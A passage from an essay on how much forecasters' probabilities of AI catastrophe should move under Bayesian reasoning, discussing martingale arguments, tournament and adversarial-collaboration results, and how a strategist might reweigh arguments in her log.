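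Kwa expected fewer one-point moves in practice, because important evidence comes in lumps, and guessed that an ideal market price would move by a point in about half of all weeks. A commenter named Lawrence thought even this understated the effect of the lumps. With steps of ten points instead of one, the expected number of moves falls from 2,500 to 25. In an extreme case, a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years, and gets no evidence except whether it has happened yet. Her credence falls by about a tenth of a point each week without a catastrophe. It moves by more than a point only in the week of the catastrophe, if it happens, so she should expect an average of half of one such week over the ten years.

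The average number of steps can also mislead. Starting at 1%, the random walk takes 99 steps on average, but half the time it ends after one. Another commenter objected that the martingale property does not imply a random walk with equal steps, because it does not determine the size of the changes.

Kwa replied that share prices also move unevenly. The S&P 500 often moves 1% in a week but moves 10% only a couple of times a decade. He and Lawrence then agreed on a joint statement that some models of the evidence imply one-point changes in most weeks and others do not, but that such changes remain common as long as ten-point events account for less than half of the total variance. They also agreed that the model in which no evidence arrives before the catastrophe almost never describes a sufficiently smart reasoner. Lawrence remained unsure whether most people should be changing their estimates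 this often.

That compromise is reasonable, and it doesn't affect the theorem on total movement. One commenter's probability of catastrophe had been changing by five points every one to three weeks. The commenter concluded that this was too much, because by the random-walk calculation about ten such changes a year would be normal. At one change every two weeks, total movement would reach 0.25, the amount a Bayesian starting at 50% should expect, in less than four years. The strategist in the invented record exceeded that amount in a single year, so she can take little reassurance from Kwa's argument.

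Carlsmith is concerned with the direction of updates, and thinks that someone who dismisses AI risk ought to be very confident that she will never become worried. If she can easily imagine a frightening demonstration that would change her mind, her estimate should already reflect some of that worry. She can still expect her estimate to move. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and who shared the median expert's estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, would hold 6% today and expect to move four points up or down. A four-point change adds only 0.0016 to movement, so counting doublings and halvings is again the better test.

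### When debate hardly moves anyone

Too little movement has been a problem in this field as well. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought 80 superforecasters and 89 experts together for four months. Its organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Neither group moved the other much, and at the end the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

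A smaller adversarial collaboration followed in 2023, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants expected that answering the best short-term question they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

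Bayesians might have changed their minds about as little as these groups did, so the results don't necessarily show stubbornness. To go from 0.1% to 20%, a sceptic needs evidence about 250 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. That would take about 30 independent arguments for the catastrophe, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a few months of discussion would rarely supply them. The groups' starting points are harder to defend, since at least one group must have been badly wrong before the discussion began. The movement test would not detect such an error in people who never learn the outcome and hardly change their minds.

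The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Short-term accuracy therefore has not settled who was wrong about those risks, and the finding weakens the proposal to judge strategists by their record on questions that resolve quickly.

People may change their views more in response to events than to debate. After nine months of visible progress in AI, superforecasters on the newer panel raised their expectations of AI's impact nearly twice as much as the experts did. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives a strategist a reason to look for observations that would distinguish between her arguments, rather than for more arguments.

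### What the owner of a volatile record should do

The strategist with six flips can act on her record even without a statistically significant test result. She can consider what it implies about how she reads each argument, then rerate every argument in the log in one sitting, as if she had met them all on the same day. The last column shows one possible set of new ratings.

| Argument about the pause | Likelihood ratio her record implies | Ratio after reweighing |
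|---|---|---|
| 1, against | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 2, for | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 3, against | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4, for | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 5, against | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 6, for | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The new ratios for the pause multiply to 2.00 and those against it to 1.98, so her credence is still 0.60. But if she had used these ratios from the start, her credence would never have fallen below 0.50, and her movement over the year would have been 0.024 instead of 0.39. She should rate a reply together with the argument it answers, because a reply that completely refutes an argument cancels it but adds no further evidence. It also helps to rate the list again in a shuffled order, or have a colleague do so, and see whether the total changes.

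The 0.60 reflects only the arguments she has found, and her record gives her good reason to expect another reversal. She can estimate its probability from the log, which also contains the arguments that left her verdict alone. If she uses the rule of succession from the previous section, six reversals in a row give a probability of 7/8. If she expects each reversal to turn 0.60 into 0.40 or back, the credence she should hold today is

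$$\frac{0.6 + \frac{7}{8}\times 0.4}{1+\frac{7}{8}} \approx 0.51$$

When the seventh argument arrives and tips the balance against the pause, she should move to 0.49.
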